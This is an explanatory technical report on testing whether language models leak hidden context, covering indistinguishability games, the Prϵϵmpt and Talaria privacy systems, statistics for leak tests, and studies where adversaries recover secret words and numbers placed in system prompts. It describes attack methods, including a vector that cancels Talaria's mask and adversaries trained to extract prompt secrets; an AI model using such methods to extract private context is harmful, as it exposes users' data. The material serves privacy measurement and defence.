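1. A useful database lets its users learn answers that they couldn't have predicted. Write these answers as a string of bits, w.
2. A helper who can see all the data picks a secret y that the database doesn't reveal by itself.
3. The helper uses a standard procedure to distil w into a shorter string r, which looks random to anybody who doesn't know w.
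4. The helper combines y with r bit by bit, as in a one-time pad, and gives the adversary the result, along with instructions for computing r from w.
5. The adversary queries the database to get w, computes r, and removes it to recover y.

Without the database, the helper's note is a one-time-pad ciphertext and reveals essentially nothing about y. Adding noise to the database's answers doesn't prevent the attack if the noisy answers stay close to the truth, because an error-tolerant version of step 3 produces the same r. The proof assumes that the answers are unpredictable enough to supply a pad as long as the secret.

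Encryption avoids this problem because a helper who knows the message still can't predict what the eavesdropper will see. The helper and the eavesdropper therefore have no shared string to use as a pad, whereas a useful answer gives them one.

The same trick works with the email assistant. Suppose its replies reveal to the landlord whether the user is free on Tuesday, which an outsider would think equally likely to be true or false. A cousin who knows the whole profile sends the landlord one word: "same" if the user is free and has been bankrupt, or if neither is true, and "different" otherwise. The landlord can't learn anything about the bankruptcy from the cousin's word or the assistant's reply alone, but can use both to work out whether the user has been bankrupt.

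Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that the adversary in the proof is "arguably contrived" but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". No assistant can guarantee that its replies will never help a reader learn something new about the user, whatever else the reader knows. An experimenter can still test a narrower claim by changing the bankruptcy line and leaving the rest of the profile alone. In the Tuesday example, the replies would be the same either way, so the advantage in the two-context game would be zero even though the landlord has learned of the bankruptcy. The game measures only how the line affects the replies, not what a reader can work out by combining them with other knowledge.

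### Allowing only pairs that deserve the same answer

The solution is to exclude pairs of inputs that a useful system has to distinguish, just as the encryption game excludes pairs of messages with unequal lengths. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite order-preserving encryption as a precedent for excluding more pairs. This kind of encryption lets a database sort encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The ciphertexts have to reveal the order of the numbers, so the game allows only pairs of sequences with the same order.

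For a language model, the rule would allow two contexts only if every permitted question should get the same answer in both. The two versions of the profile qualify if the landlord asks when the user can view a flat, but not if the landlord asks, with the user's consent, about the user's credit history, because the honest answers would then differ. Under this rule, a model can be useful and still leave every adversary with zero advantage.

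Two inputs count as having "the same answer" only if their answers should be exactly the same. People who earn $50,000 and $50,100 should get almost identical advice about saving, but requiring a negligible advantage for every pair $100 apart would make the advice too uniform. By the triangle inequality, 500 such steps would make the advice for $50,000 indistinguishable from the advice for $100,000. For quantities like income, the permitted advantage has to grow with the distance between the two values.

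Somebody also has to decide which prompts are equivalent. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that a meaningful measure of similarity between prompts is hard to choose, and that prompts that look safe can still contain identifying details. *SharedRequest* (2026) lets users help decide. It attaches a list of acceptable alternatives to a private attribute, and its guarantee covers only swaps within that list. If the attribute were the whole prompt and the list contained every possible text, the guarantee would become ordinary differential privacy.

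With fewer pairs, a low advantage shows only that the answers reveal nothing beyond what the rule allows them to depend on. Dwork and Naor make a similar point about secure function evaluation, in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing except the result. If two colleagues use it to compute their average salary, each can use the average and their own salary to work out what the other earns, even though the protocol reveals only the average.

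### A trained model has no security parameter

"Negligible" describes how an advantage shrinks as the security parameter grows. A trained model is fixed, so once someone has chosen the contexts, questions and sampling settings, the best possible advantage is a single number, such as 0.03, to which the asymptotic definition does not apply.

The number of weights in a model is not a substitute for key length, because nothing in ordinary training pushes the adversary's advantage towards zero as the model gets bigger. Lengthening a key from 128 to 256 bits also adds only modestly to the work of the people who have it, while squaring the number of keys an adversary would have to try. Temperature is the closest thing a model has to key length, but raising it makes the answers worse for legitimate users as well as the adversary.

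Concrete security, which Bellare and colleagues developed for ciphers, is a better fit. An experimenter can report an advantage together with the number of responses, the permitted questions and the adversary's access to the model. But the advantages will be far larger than those in cryptography. In the AES example, the adversary's advantage stayed below 2⁻⁵⁵ after about a terabyte of encrypted data. If one reply from an assistant allows an advantage of at most 0.01, 100 independent replies allow at most 0.63. Because there is no key to lengthen, an operator who wants a wider margin has to restrict the number of replies or change the system.

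### No proof limits every adversary

No experiment could measure an advantage of 2⁻⁵⁵. Cryptographers derive such figures with a reduction, which turns any successful adversary into a way to solve a problem that experts believe is infeasible. For Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, that problem is telling squares from certain non-squares without knowing the secret primes. The experts could be wrong, but if they are right, the reduction rules out every efficient adversary, including those nobody has thought of yet.

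Many encryption schemes have a proof that any efficient adversary able to win the game could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard, such as factoring. An adversary that detects a bankruptcy from an assistant's emails hasn't solved any such problem. Developers train models to produce good text, and no known theorem establishes which parts of the context won't affect that text. A classifier's success therefore gives only a lower bound on the best advantage an adversary could achieve.

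An experimenter with the model's weights can estimate the total variation distance, which limits how well any adversary can do. But each estimate covers only one pair of contexts and one way of choosing questions, and there are too many contexts and questions to check one at a time.

The same gap appears when people use a language model to hide the sensitive details in a prompt. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that this approach cannot be analyzed rigorously because models are probabilistic and have no specification. The missing specification seems to be the real obstacle, since secure encryption is probabilistic too. The researchers compared their own system, Prϵϵmpt, with Papillon, which uses a local language model to rewrite prompts. In a translation task, Papillon caught 71% of the distinct sensitive values and Prϵϵmpt caught 97%.

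Proofs become possible when designers put a mechanism with known mathematical properties around the model. Differential privacy, a weaker standard than cryptographic indistinguishability, is one way to do this. Another is to transform the data before the model's operator sees it.

### Prϵϵmpt: a game about the disguised prompt

Prϵϵmpt runs on the user's own computer, and the adversary is the model's operator, who sees only the disguised prompts. A labelling program finds the sensitive items, and Prϵϵmpt handles them in two ways:

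- **Encryption:** If only an item's format matters to the answer, as with names and card numbers, Prϵϵmpt replaces it using format-preserving encryption. The US Social Security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. The user's computer keeps the key and restores the original items in the answer.
- **Noise:** If the model has to reason about a number, such as an age or a salary, Prϵϵmpt replaces it with a random value that is more likely to be close to the original than far from it. No key can undo this.

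Keeping the format of encrypted items helps the model answer correctly. In a test on 31 factual questions, GPT-4 answered all of them correctly with Prϵϵmpt's format-preserving encryption. Accuracy fell to 77% when the replacements had the wrong format, and to 71% when AES turned the items into random bytes.

Unlike the game with a bare model, the game for the encrypted items has a key, a security parameter and a reduction to the security of the encryption scheme. The proof is another hybrid argument, which changes one sensitive item at a time and adds up the advantages. If two prompts differ only in encrypted items, the total advantage is negligible.

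The guarantee for the noisy numbers is much weaker. The theorem as printed limits the advantage to e^(lε) plus a negligible term, where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two prompts, and a smaller ε means more noise. This limit is never below 1, so it rules nothing out. The property that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove for their noise implies a better one, leaving out the negligible term:

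advantage ≤ (e^(lε) − 1) / (e^(lε) + 1)

With ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.24 for two ages one year apart and 0.99 for two ages ten years apart. The guarantee therefore protects a person's exact age but barely limits how well an adversary can tell whether they are 30 or 40. This is deliberate, on the view that an approximate age is less sensitive and that the model needs it. More noise (a smaller ε) would hide more but make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of financial questions, GPT-4o's median error was 40% at ε = 0.1 and 2.4% at ε = 2.

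The guarantee also excludes anything the labelling program misses. The version of the paper published in 2026 adds the missed items to the permitted leakage, so the theorem remains true but protects less. The sentence "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage" has no sensitive item to replace, so it would go to the operator unchanged.

Repeated values also leak information. Format-preserving encryption is deterministic, and Prϵϵmpt gives each user one key, so the same card number always gets the same replacement. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which describes a similar system and game, lists repeated values within a session as permitted leakage, along with the surrounding text, the position and type of each item, the layout of dates, and the gender and token count of names.

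Numbers disguised with noise have the opposite problem, because repeated prompts reveal more when the disguise is fresh each time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* with synthetic small businesses that repeatedly ask a model about the same prices and costs. Their adversary knew how each disguise worked and had typical prices and profit margins for the sector. It succeeded if it estimated a firm's margin to within five percentage points. Under three of the four disguises, including the money disguise from Prϵϵmpt's released code, seeing one prompt raised its success rate by at most 4.4 percentage points over guessing from the sector figures alone. After 16 prompts with fresh randomness, it recovered some of the hidden figures significantly more often under every disguise, though for Prϵϵmpt this depended on the noise setting. Under a disguise that preserves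 the order of numbers, its success rate for margins rose from 25.0% to 59.4%.

With that disguise, the adversary's success rate after repeated prompts was 29.4 percentage points higher with fresh secrets than with a single reused one. In encryption, fresh randomness stops an eavesdropper from recognising a repeated message. But these disguised numbers must stay informative enough for the model to use, so each fresh disguise gives the adversary another imprecise reading of the same value. The adversary can combine these readings, whereas a reused secret only repeats the same one.

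Li and colleagues also found that the released code doesn't provide the guarantee in the paper. The code sets the range of possible replacements by the size of the original number. A 2 can replace 99 but never 100, so an operator who sees a 2 can rule out 100. No finite ε holds for two numbers with different ranges, such as 99 and 100.

None of these guarantees limits what the finished answer reveals to other people. The operator learns nothing extra from the model's raw answer, because the model computed it from a prompt the operator could already see. But the user's computer then puts the real names and card numbers back into the answer, and Prϵϵmpt does not protect them if the user forwards it to someone else, such as a landlord.

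### Talaria: a game about data sent to the cloud

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that hides both the prompt and the answer from the company whose computers run the model. Talaria uses a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of a cloud computer whose memory the cloud company can't read. The company's processors do the heavy multiplications by the model's weights, and the virtual machine does everything else, including drawing the tokens.

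Let E be the table of numbers that represents the text at some stage of the calculation, and W a table of weights. The virtual machine has to obtain EW without having W or revealing E, so it sends the company E + M, where M is a random mask. The company returns (E + M)W, which equals EW + MW, and the virtual machine subtracts MW to get EW exactly.

The virtual machine builds its masks from a public table, M_pub, so that it can calculate MW without having W. During setup, it sends M_pub to the company and gets back M_pub·W. For each new token, it draws a secret table, M_pvt, and uses the mask M = M_pvt·M_pub. It then calculates MW by multiplying M_pvt by the stored M_pub·W.

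Huang and colleagues use the standard cryptographic definition of security. For any two tables E₁ and E₂, an efficient adversary that sees the masked version of one of them must have only a negligible advantage in guessing which one it saw. The security parameter is the length of a secret random seed. Unlike the game for Prϵϵmpt, this one doesn't need to exclude tables that should get different answers. The virtual machine can remove the mask, so the client can still use data that looks like noise to the company.

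However, the masks as described don't meet this definition. M_pub has fewer rows than columns, so the company can calculate a nonzero vector v for which M_pub·v = 0. When the company multiplies the masked table by v, it gets Ev + M_pvt·M_pub·v = Ev, and it can check whether this matches E₁v or E₂v. For this reason, the paper's appendix warns against confining masks to a publicly known subspace. Adding enough rows to M_pub would solve the problem, but the client's side could then work out W from M_pub·W, and Talaria is also supposed to keep the weights secret from the client.

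The paper's experiments don't reveal this weakness. The strongest of three existing attacks recovered about 97.5% of the prompt's tokens from unmasked data and an average of 1.34% from masked data. As Huang and colleagues describe them, none of the three uses a vector like v to cancel the mask, so their failure is weak evidence that the mask would stop an adversary that does.

Even with a sound mask, Talaria would protect the text only from the cloud company. Huang and colleagues designed it to leave the model's answers unchanged. With a fixed seed and a deterministic sampler, the answers with and without Talaria matched token for token on all four of their datasets. If the email assistant ran on Talaria, the landlord would get the same replies as before and have the same advantage.

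## What a finite number of trials can show

An experimenter can estimate an adversary's advantage by playing the game many times and counting the wins. Enough wins show that the model's responses leak information about the hidden input, but the experimenter can't rule out a leak, however many times the adversary loses.

### How many trials an estimate needs

If the adversary wins w of N independent games, the estimated advantage is A = 2w/N − 1. The usual 95% confidence interval around it is

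A ± 1.96 · √((1 − A²) / N)

Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals contain the true advantage. Suppose the landlord sees one reply per game and guesses correctly in 220 of 400 games. The estimated advantage is 0.10, and the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.198. This result is weak evidence of a leak and leaves its size very uncertain.

When the advantage is close to zero, A² hardly matters, and an interval that extends a distance a on either side of the estimate takes about 3.84/a² games:

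| Half-width of the interval | Independent games needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 384 |
| 0.01 | about 38,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 384 million |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | about 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

Each game counts as one trial, no matter how many responses the adversary sees. If each game has 100 responses, 38,000 games require 3.8 million responses.

Detecting a leak reliably takes more games than the table suggests. If the true advantage is 0.10, the estimate from 384 games will fall below 0.10 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. About 780 games give an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models, which includes a calculator for this kind of planning.

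The formula for the interval assumes that the number of wins follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation in small experiments. *Position* (2025) advises against using the formula for language models when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if an adversary wins 20 games out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width around an advantage of 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, shows only that the advantage is probably at least 0.66.

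No test can confirm that a model meets a cryptographic standard. At a million games per second, the games in the last row of the table would take about 150 billion years to play, and that row's target of 2⁻⁴⁰ is lax compared with the 2⁻⁵⁵ in the AES example.

A different kind of test wouldn't get around this problem. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) studied how to check a program's claim to be differentially private, which means that changing one record in its data can change the probability of any output only by a limited amount. They proved that if a test can check such a claim with r outputs per database, then for every program that clearly violates the claim, there are two databases, differing in one record, that an adversary could tell apart from r outputs at least two thirds of the time. So if a violation takes a trillion outputs to exploit,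 a test that rules it out also needs at least a trillion. The strictest form of differential privacy can't be verified from any finite number of outputs, because a program violates it if even one output, however rare, is possible with one database and impossible with the other.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If the interval for an adversary's advantage runs from 0.48 to 0.52, the best possible advantage is very probably at least 0.48. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.02, this adversary failed, but the best possible advantage could still be as high as 1.

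Changing the adversary can greatly change the measured advantage even when the texts stay the same. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, models wrote stories after receiving a secret word that they were told not to reveal. A reader model then saw two stories and picked the one whose author had been given a particular word. On stories by DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek itself was right 77.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 86.7% of the time, which raises the advantage from 0.55 to 0.73. On stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, Opus scored 66.2%, lower than Sonnet's own 70.5%.

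No method of building an adversary works best on every system. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, studied learning methods that approach the performance of the best possible adversary as they get more practice data. None of these methods can guarantee how close it is after a given number of examples. In one simulation, a method that looks for the most similar earlier output needed 333 examples to converge, while a method that counts exact repetitions needed 35,016. In another, which the researchers designed to mislead the similarity method, that method needed 29,863 examples and the counting method needed 22,908. They recommend trying several methods.

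Weak adversaries have misled researchers about language models. In membership inference, the adversary guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data, and methods that used little compute often did no better than chance. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test a stronger adversary, which compares the target model's behaviour on a record with that of other models, some trained on the record and some not. It did clearly better than chance, though its success was modest under realistic training conditions. Adding comparison models helped at first, but going from 128 to 256 improved the adversary's score by only 0.2%.

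A plateau like this shows the limit of one type of adversary. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) analysed a simple case in which a program publishes a noisy average of n records. The adversary guesses whether a given record was among them, and it can study other records from the same population. If it doesn't know how the measurements in a record vary together, it may need on the order of n + n²ρ² other records to reliably beat guessing, where ρ is the size of the noise relative to the natural spread of the data. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million records, a hundred times as many as the program used. An adversary that already knows how the measurements vary together needs only about a hundred other records. Existing membership inference methods can't benefit from so much data, because they use it only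 to decide how high a score should count as a "yes". Haghifam and colleagues conclude that existing privacy tests may underestimate the risk.

An experimenter who can see the model's token probabilities can also get an upper limit by estimating the total variation distance. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) show that, for responses of n tokens and an error of ε, this takes on the order of n/ε² requests for next-token probabilities, and that no method can do substantially better. If the experimenter can only choose the beginning of a response and sample the next token, the paper's method takes roughly n²K/ε² requests, where K is the largest number of tokens the model can choose from at any step. For 100 tokens, an error of 0.05 and 20 possible tokens, these formulas give 40,000 and 80 million requests, ignoring constant and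 logarithmic factors.

Real systems can return slightly different probabilities for the same request, so a naive comparison may find a distance between a model and itself. Price and colleagues reduced this error by averaging repeated requests. With more repetitions, the estimated distance between two settings that ran the same code kept shrinking, while the distance between two settings that really differed levelled off above zero.

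### Scores below 50%

An adversary that is right 42% of the time has an advantage of −0.16. If it reverses every guess, it will be right 58% of the time, for an advantage of 0.16. If the responses revealed nothing, its expected accuracy would be 50%, so accuracy well below 50% is also evidence of a leak.

When the instructions in *Can You Keep a Secret?* told models to avoid any theme associated with the secret word, GPT-5.4 picked the right one of its own stories in only 37 of 420 trials (8.8%), far below the 50% expected by chance. It looked for the story that resembled the word, but it had written the right story to avoid that resemblance. Reversing its guesses gives a success rate of 91.2%, an advantage of 0.82.

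The experimenter has to decide on the reversal before the scored trials, for example from a pilot run. Otherwise, chance alone produces an apparent leak. If the true advantage is zero, an experimenter who runs 100 trials and always reports the better direction will find an advantage of about 0.08 on average. A two-sided test, which allows for deviations in both directions, can show that a leak exists without a decision in advance, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* uses this kind of test. But estimating the size of a small reversed advantage still requires fresh trials.

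### What an average hides

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary adversaries. The first always guesses correctly for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an advantage of 0.001, but the first completely exposes a few people, while the second is practically useless.

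They found a similar problem with a real method, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. The method's accuracy was 60%, for an advantage of 0.20. But of the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which it ranked as most likely to be in the training data, only 48% were. Of the 1% with the largest errors, none were. The method could therefore identify some non-members with confidence, but it couldn't do the same for members.

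Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most adversaries compute a score and answer "yes" if it exceeds a threshold, so the experimenter can raise the threshold until false positives are rare and count how many true cases the adversary identifies. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method based on the model's errors identified no true cases.

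This matters for prompts, as in the email assistant example, where the formal greeting and the telltale phrase each gave an advantage of 0.10 from one reply. An adversary that relies on the phrase has a true positive rate of 10% with no false positives. But one that relies on the greeting has to ignore nearly all formal greetings to keep its false positive rate at 0.1%, which reduces its true positive rate to only 0.12%. If both possible answers are sensitive, such as which of two companies a user works for, the experimenter should also check how often the adversary can be confident of the other answer.

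Researchers still use this measure. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it as a primary result and the AUC only as a supplement. The AUC is the probability that the adversary gives a random true case a higher score than a random false one, so it averages over all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms to be useful. Hayes and colleagues nevertheless chose the AUC as their main measure, partly because it is easier to display. They also warn that a few changed guesses can change the result a lot at very low false-alarm rates.

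Low false positive rates also take many trials to establish. If an adversary raises no false alarms in n games with c₀, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 such games, even with no false alarms.

### Rules for a valid test

The experimenter should choose the hidden bit with a new coin toss for each game. If all the c₀ games run in the morning and all the c₁ games in the evening, and the provider updates the model at noon, an adversary can win by detecting the update. Hayes and colleagues point out that some membership inference tests had a similar flaw because the non-members were newer texts than the members.

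When the adversary compares two texts, their order also affects the result. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time when the researchers tried only one order. They then ran every pair in both orders, so that an adversary that always picks the first story scores exactly 50%.

The trials used to build the adversary, including those used to choose its threshold, must be separate from the trials used to score it. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of a system with a known level of privacy and calculated a lower bound on the leak that should have been too high in at most 5% of tests. When they chose the threshold that gave the highest bound on the scored trials, the bound was too high more often as they used more data. In the setting with the highest error rate, it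 was too high in 1.8% of tests with 100 samples of each kind, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

Dorseuil and colleagues found this mistake in several published privacy tests. When they recalculated the results with valid methods, the lower bounds fell by 5% to 93%, though part of the drop came from the fact that the valid methods give more conservative bounds. Valid methods include fixing the threshold in advance and choosing it on a separate part of the data. As a default, Dorseuil and colleagues suggest splitting the data into five parts, choosing a threshold on each part in turn and testing it on the other four. The experimenter makes each of the five bounds strict enough to allow for choosing among them, then reports the highest. The experimenter must also pick the method before seeing the scores, since choosing the best of several valid bounds introduces the same bias.

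Trying many prompts causes a similar problem. If an experimenter tests 20 prompts that leak nothing, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With 400 trials per prompt, the best of the 20 will typically show an advantage of about 0.09. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each prompt would be tested at the 0.25% level. *evalci* offers Holm's method, which is less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each success. It applies the method to every comparison so that nobody can leave out the failures. The experimenter can also use a pilot run to choose one prompt and then score only that prompt on new trials.

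*Can You Keep a Secret?* includes a result that fails the Bonferroni correction, although a note in the paper counts it among those that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right story in 169 of 379 trials, or 44.6%. A fair coin would land at least that far from half about 4% of the time, but the researchers ran the same test on seven models, which lowers the threshold to at most 0.7%.

A test also needs a control without a secret. If the experimenter runs the whole procedure with the same context on both sides, the advantage should be close to zero, and any other result points to a fault in the set-up. When the adversary has to name the secret, the control shows how often it does so by luck. Responses that hardly vary are also a useful check. In the short-joke task in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Opus wrote the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words, and readers scored between 46% and 55%.

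Trials that reuse the same text are not independent. The main experiment in *Can You Keep a Secret?* has 420 trials per model but only 15 stories, one for each word. It uses all 105 pairs of stories, in both orders and with each of the two words as the target. Each word is therefore the target in 28 trials, which all use the same story for that word. GPT-5.4 was right in every trial for "entropy" and wrong in every trial for "bracket", but each result depends heavily on a single story.

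*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses a standard formula to correct for this kind of overlap. If n trials fall into groups of m, and ρ is now the correlation between trials in the same group, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With groups of 28 and a correlation of 0.5, the 420 trials are worth about 29. When the instructions only told GPT-5.4 not to reveal the word, its score was 41.9%, an advantage of −0.16. With 420 independent trials, the interval would run from about −0.26 to −0.07, which excludes zero. With 29, it would run from about −0.52 to 0.20, which doesn't. Opus's advantage of 0.56 on its own stories would survive, with an interval from about 0.26 to 0.86. Even this correction may be too small, because every story also appears as the wrong answer in other trials.

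An experimenter who doesn't know the correlation can estimate the uncertainty from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which count a group as one observation if its trials always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated. *evalci* instead resamples whole groups at random to see how much the result varies. Fifteen groups are few for either method, and *Position* found that intervals based on the bell curve can fail for grouped data. Having the model write a new story for every trial is safer.

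## Experiments with secrets placed in the prompt

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether language models can keep a secret out of their writing. Ari Holtzman and Peter West gave models a secret word and asked for a story. Fairoze and colleagues gave models a secret number, or facts about a user, and asked for lists, tables and emails. No story contained its secret word, and no model revealed its number when asked directly. Adversaries in both studies still guessed many of the secrets.

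Holtzman and West used an ordinary language model as the adversary, without training it for the task. Fairoze and colleagues trained a separate adversary on each model's responses. This difference helps explain why their results differ for some models.

### Secret words in stories

*Can You Keep a Secret?* used 15 secret words: five objects (umbrella, lighthouse, violin, cactus, telescope), five abstract ideas (justice, patience, entropy, nostalgia, freedom) and five words that Holtzman and West considered neutral (bracket, Tuesday, copper, margin, invoice). The system prompt gave the model one word and told it not to mention, refer to or hint at it. The model then wrote a short story. The adversary, normally another copy of the same model, saw two stories written under different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word.

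Other versions of the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, told the model to avoid all themes and images associated with the word, or told it to focus on a different word. A control prompt contained no secret word.

The table shows how often the adversary picked the right story, where chance is 50%. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the adversary read one story and had up to 20 guesses at the word.

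| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Told not to reveal, word in user's message | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 88.6% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 79.5% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 93.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 86.9% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | – | 1 of 30 |
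| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | – | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 55.5% | 1 of 30 |

Some leaks are obvious to a human reader. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet described a stringed instrument and its bow.

Each model's 420 trials reuse the same 15 stories, so they count as only about 29 independent trials under the correction from the previous section. After this correction, the first-column results for Llama 4, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet are still good evidence of a leak, but those for Grok 4, Gemini and GPT-5.4 are not. If all the trials for a given word agreed, the 420 trials would count as only 15, and Sonnet's result would not be good evidence either.

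Holtzman and West also repeated the experiment with 15 random nouns and with 15 words that each model chose itself. This is better evidence than more trials on the old stories, because the models had to write new ones. Accuracy for the four leakiest models was 60% to 70% with the random nouns and 63% to 78% with the models' own words. Accuracy for GPT-5.4 was again below 50%, at 41.0% and 32.6%. Averaging its three results and applying the same correction gives an advantage of −0.23, with an interval from about −0.43 to −0.03. GPT-5.4's stories probably lean away from the secret word, but the evidence is weak.

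### Telling a model to hide the word

The stronger instruction, to avoid everything associated with the word, pushed six of the seven models well below 50%. Their stories resembled the secret word less than stories written with a different secret did. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car.

An adversary that reversed its guesses would have been right 91% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 70% to 79% for the other five. These results hold after correcting for reused stories. The stronger instruction therefore made the leak worse for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. DeepSeek was the exception, as its score fell from 77.6% to 47.5%. That is consistent with no leak, although another adversary might have found one.

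The stronger instruction did make the word much harder to name without a list of candidates. Across all seven models, the adversary named it in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. A story that avoids the topic of patience also leaves out thousands of other topics, so the avoidance helps only an adversary that already has a short list of candidates. The adversary always has such a list when the secret is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether somebody has been bankrupt, because there are only two possibilities.

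Holtzman and West also told the adversary to look for topics that a story seemed to avoid. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 59.5% for Opus and from 8.8% to 42.9% for GPT-5.4. Reversing the original guesses would have been more accurate for both models.

Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a secret can reveal it. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. The waiting room would not look suspicious on its own, but an adversary that knew Sonnet usually chose a lighthouse would notice that it was missing.

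Telling the model to focus on a decoy word worked better for some models. With Llama 4, the adversary's accuracy for the real word fell to 51%, while it could pick out the decoy 71% of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, accuracy for the real word fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. Sonnet's stories did not shift towards the decoy.

An operator using decoys as a defence would have to draw each decoy at random, independently of the secret. Holtzman and West paired each secret with a fixed decoy, such as "bracket" for "umbrella". If an operator did the same and the adversary learned the pairs, a story about brackets would reveal that the secret was "umbrella".

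The paper suggests that a model writes toward either the secret or the decoy, but never both. In 75 attempts to name a word from these stories, the adversary found the secret 12 times, the decoy 9 times, and never both in the same attempt. But if finding one were independent of finding the other, there would still be about a one in five chance of never finding both.

### Jokes and essays

Short jokes appeared to leak nothing, but jokes of about 450 words did leak for some models. The adversary was right 72% of the time for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Length doesn't fully explain this, because five-paragraph essays were nearly as long and only Llama 4's leaked clearly, at 71%. Llama 4's choice of topic revealed the secret, such as live music when the word was "violin". A stock joke involves hardly any choices, but Holtzman and West suggest that a story requires many, including a setting,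 a name and a conflict, and that the secret can influence any choice where no option is much more likely than the others.

The jokes may still reveal whether the prompt contains a secret. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. It told a joke about a library for the other four and all 15 times with the control prompt. An adversary that knew this could guess that there was a secret word whenever it saw the atom joke. In this small sample, it would have a true positive rate of 73% and no false positives, for an advantage of 0.73. The secret itself may not be the cause, since the control prompt was also worded differently and called the model a creative writer. But the choice of joke does reveal something about the prompt, which an adversary without practice would not know.

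### Secret numbers and a trained adversary

Fairoze and colleagues put a random secret number in the system prompt, either one, two, four or eight digits long, and told the model not to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then sent eight models harmless requests for random numbers, a recipe, a trivia quiz or a basketball box score. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secret numbers and collected ten responses to every request. The adversary was a small language model, which they fine-tuned on 80% of these secrets to predict the digits from the responses and scored on another 10%.

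With one-digit secrets, the adversary was right every time for six of the eight models. With two digits, it recovered every scored secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where chance is 1%. With four digits, it recovered the full number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where chance is 0.01%. With eight digits, it got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where chance is 10%. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked much less, and the paper reports no leakage from either at four digits or more.

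The most revealing requests were for lists of random numbers with as many digits as the secret. As a simplified example, suppose a model picks two-digit numbers uniformly from 00 to 99 but never writes its secret, which the adversary knows is either 47 or 82. If 82 appears, the secret must be 47, and vice versa. As with the telltale phrase in the email assistant example, most lists reveal nothing, but a single number can identify the secret. One list of 20 numbers gives an advantage of about 0.18, and ten lists give 0.87.

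The adversary always recovered the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets, so Gemini must also have changed how often it wrote numbers that resembled the secret, such as those with the same first digit. Avoiding only the secret itself would not have revealed that digit, because there are 100 million eight-digit numbers and a few hundred random ones would almost never include a particular candidate anyway.

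For the four-digit secrets, Fairoze and colleagues also built an adversary that asked for numbers beginning with the digits it had already guessed. Compared with the simpler method, it raised full recovery from 44% to 82% for Opus but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini. The improvement for Opus may not come entirely from the follow-up questions, because the new adversary was also a larger model and used 200,000 practice queries instead of 10,000.

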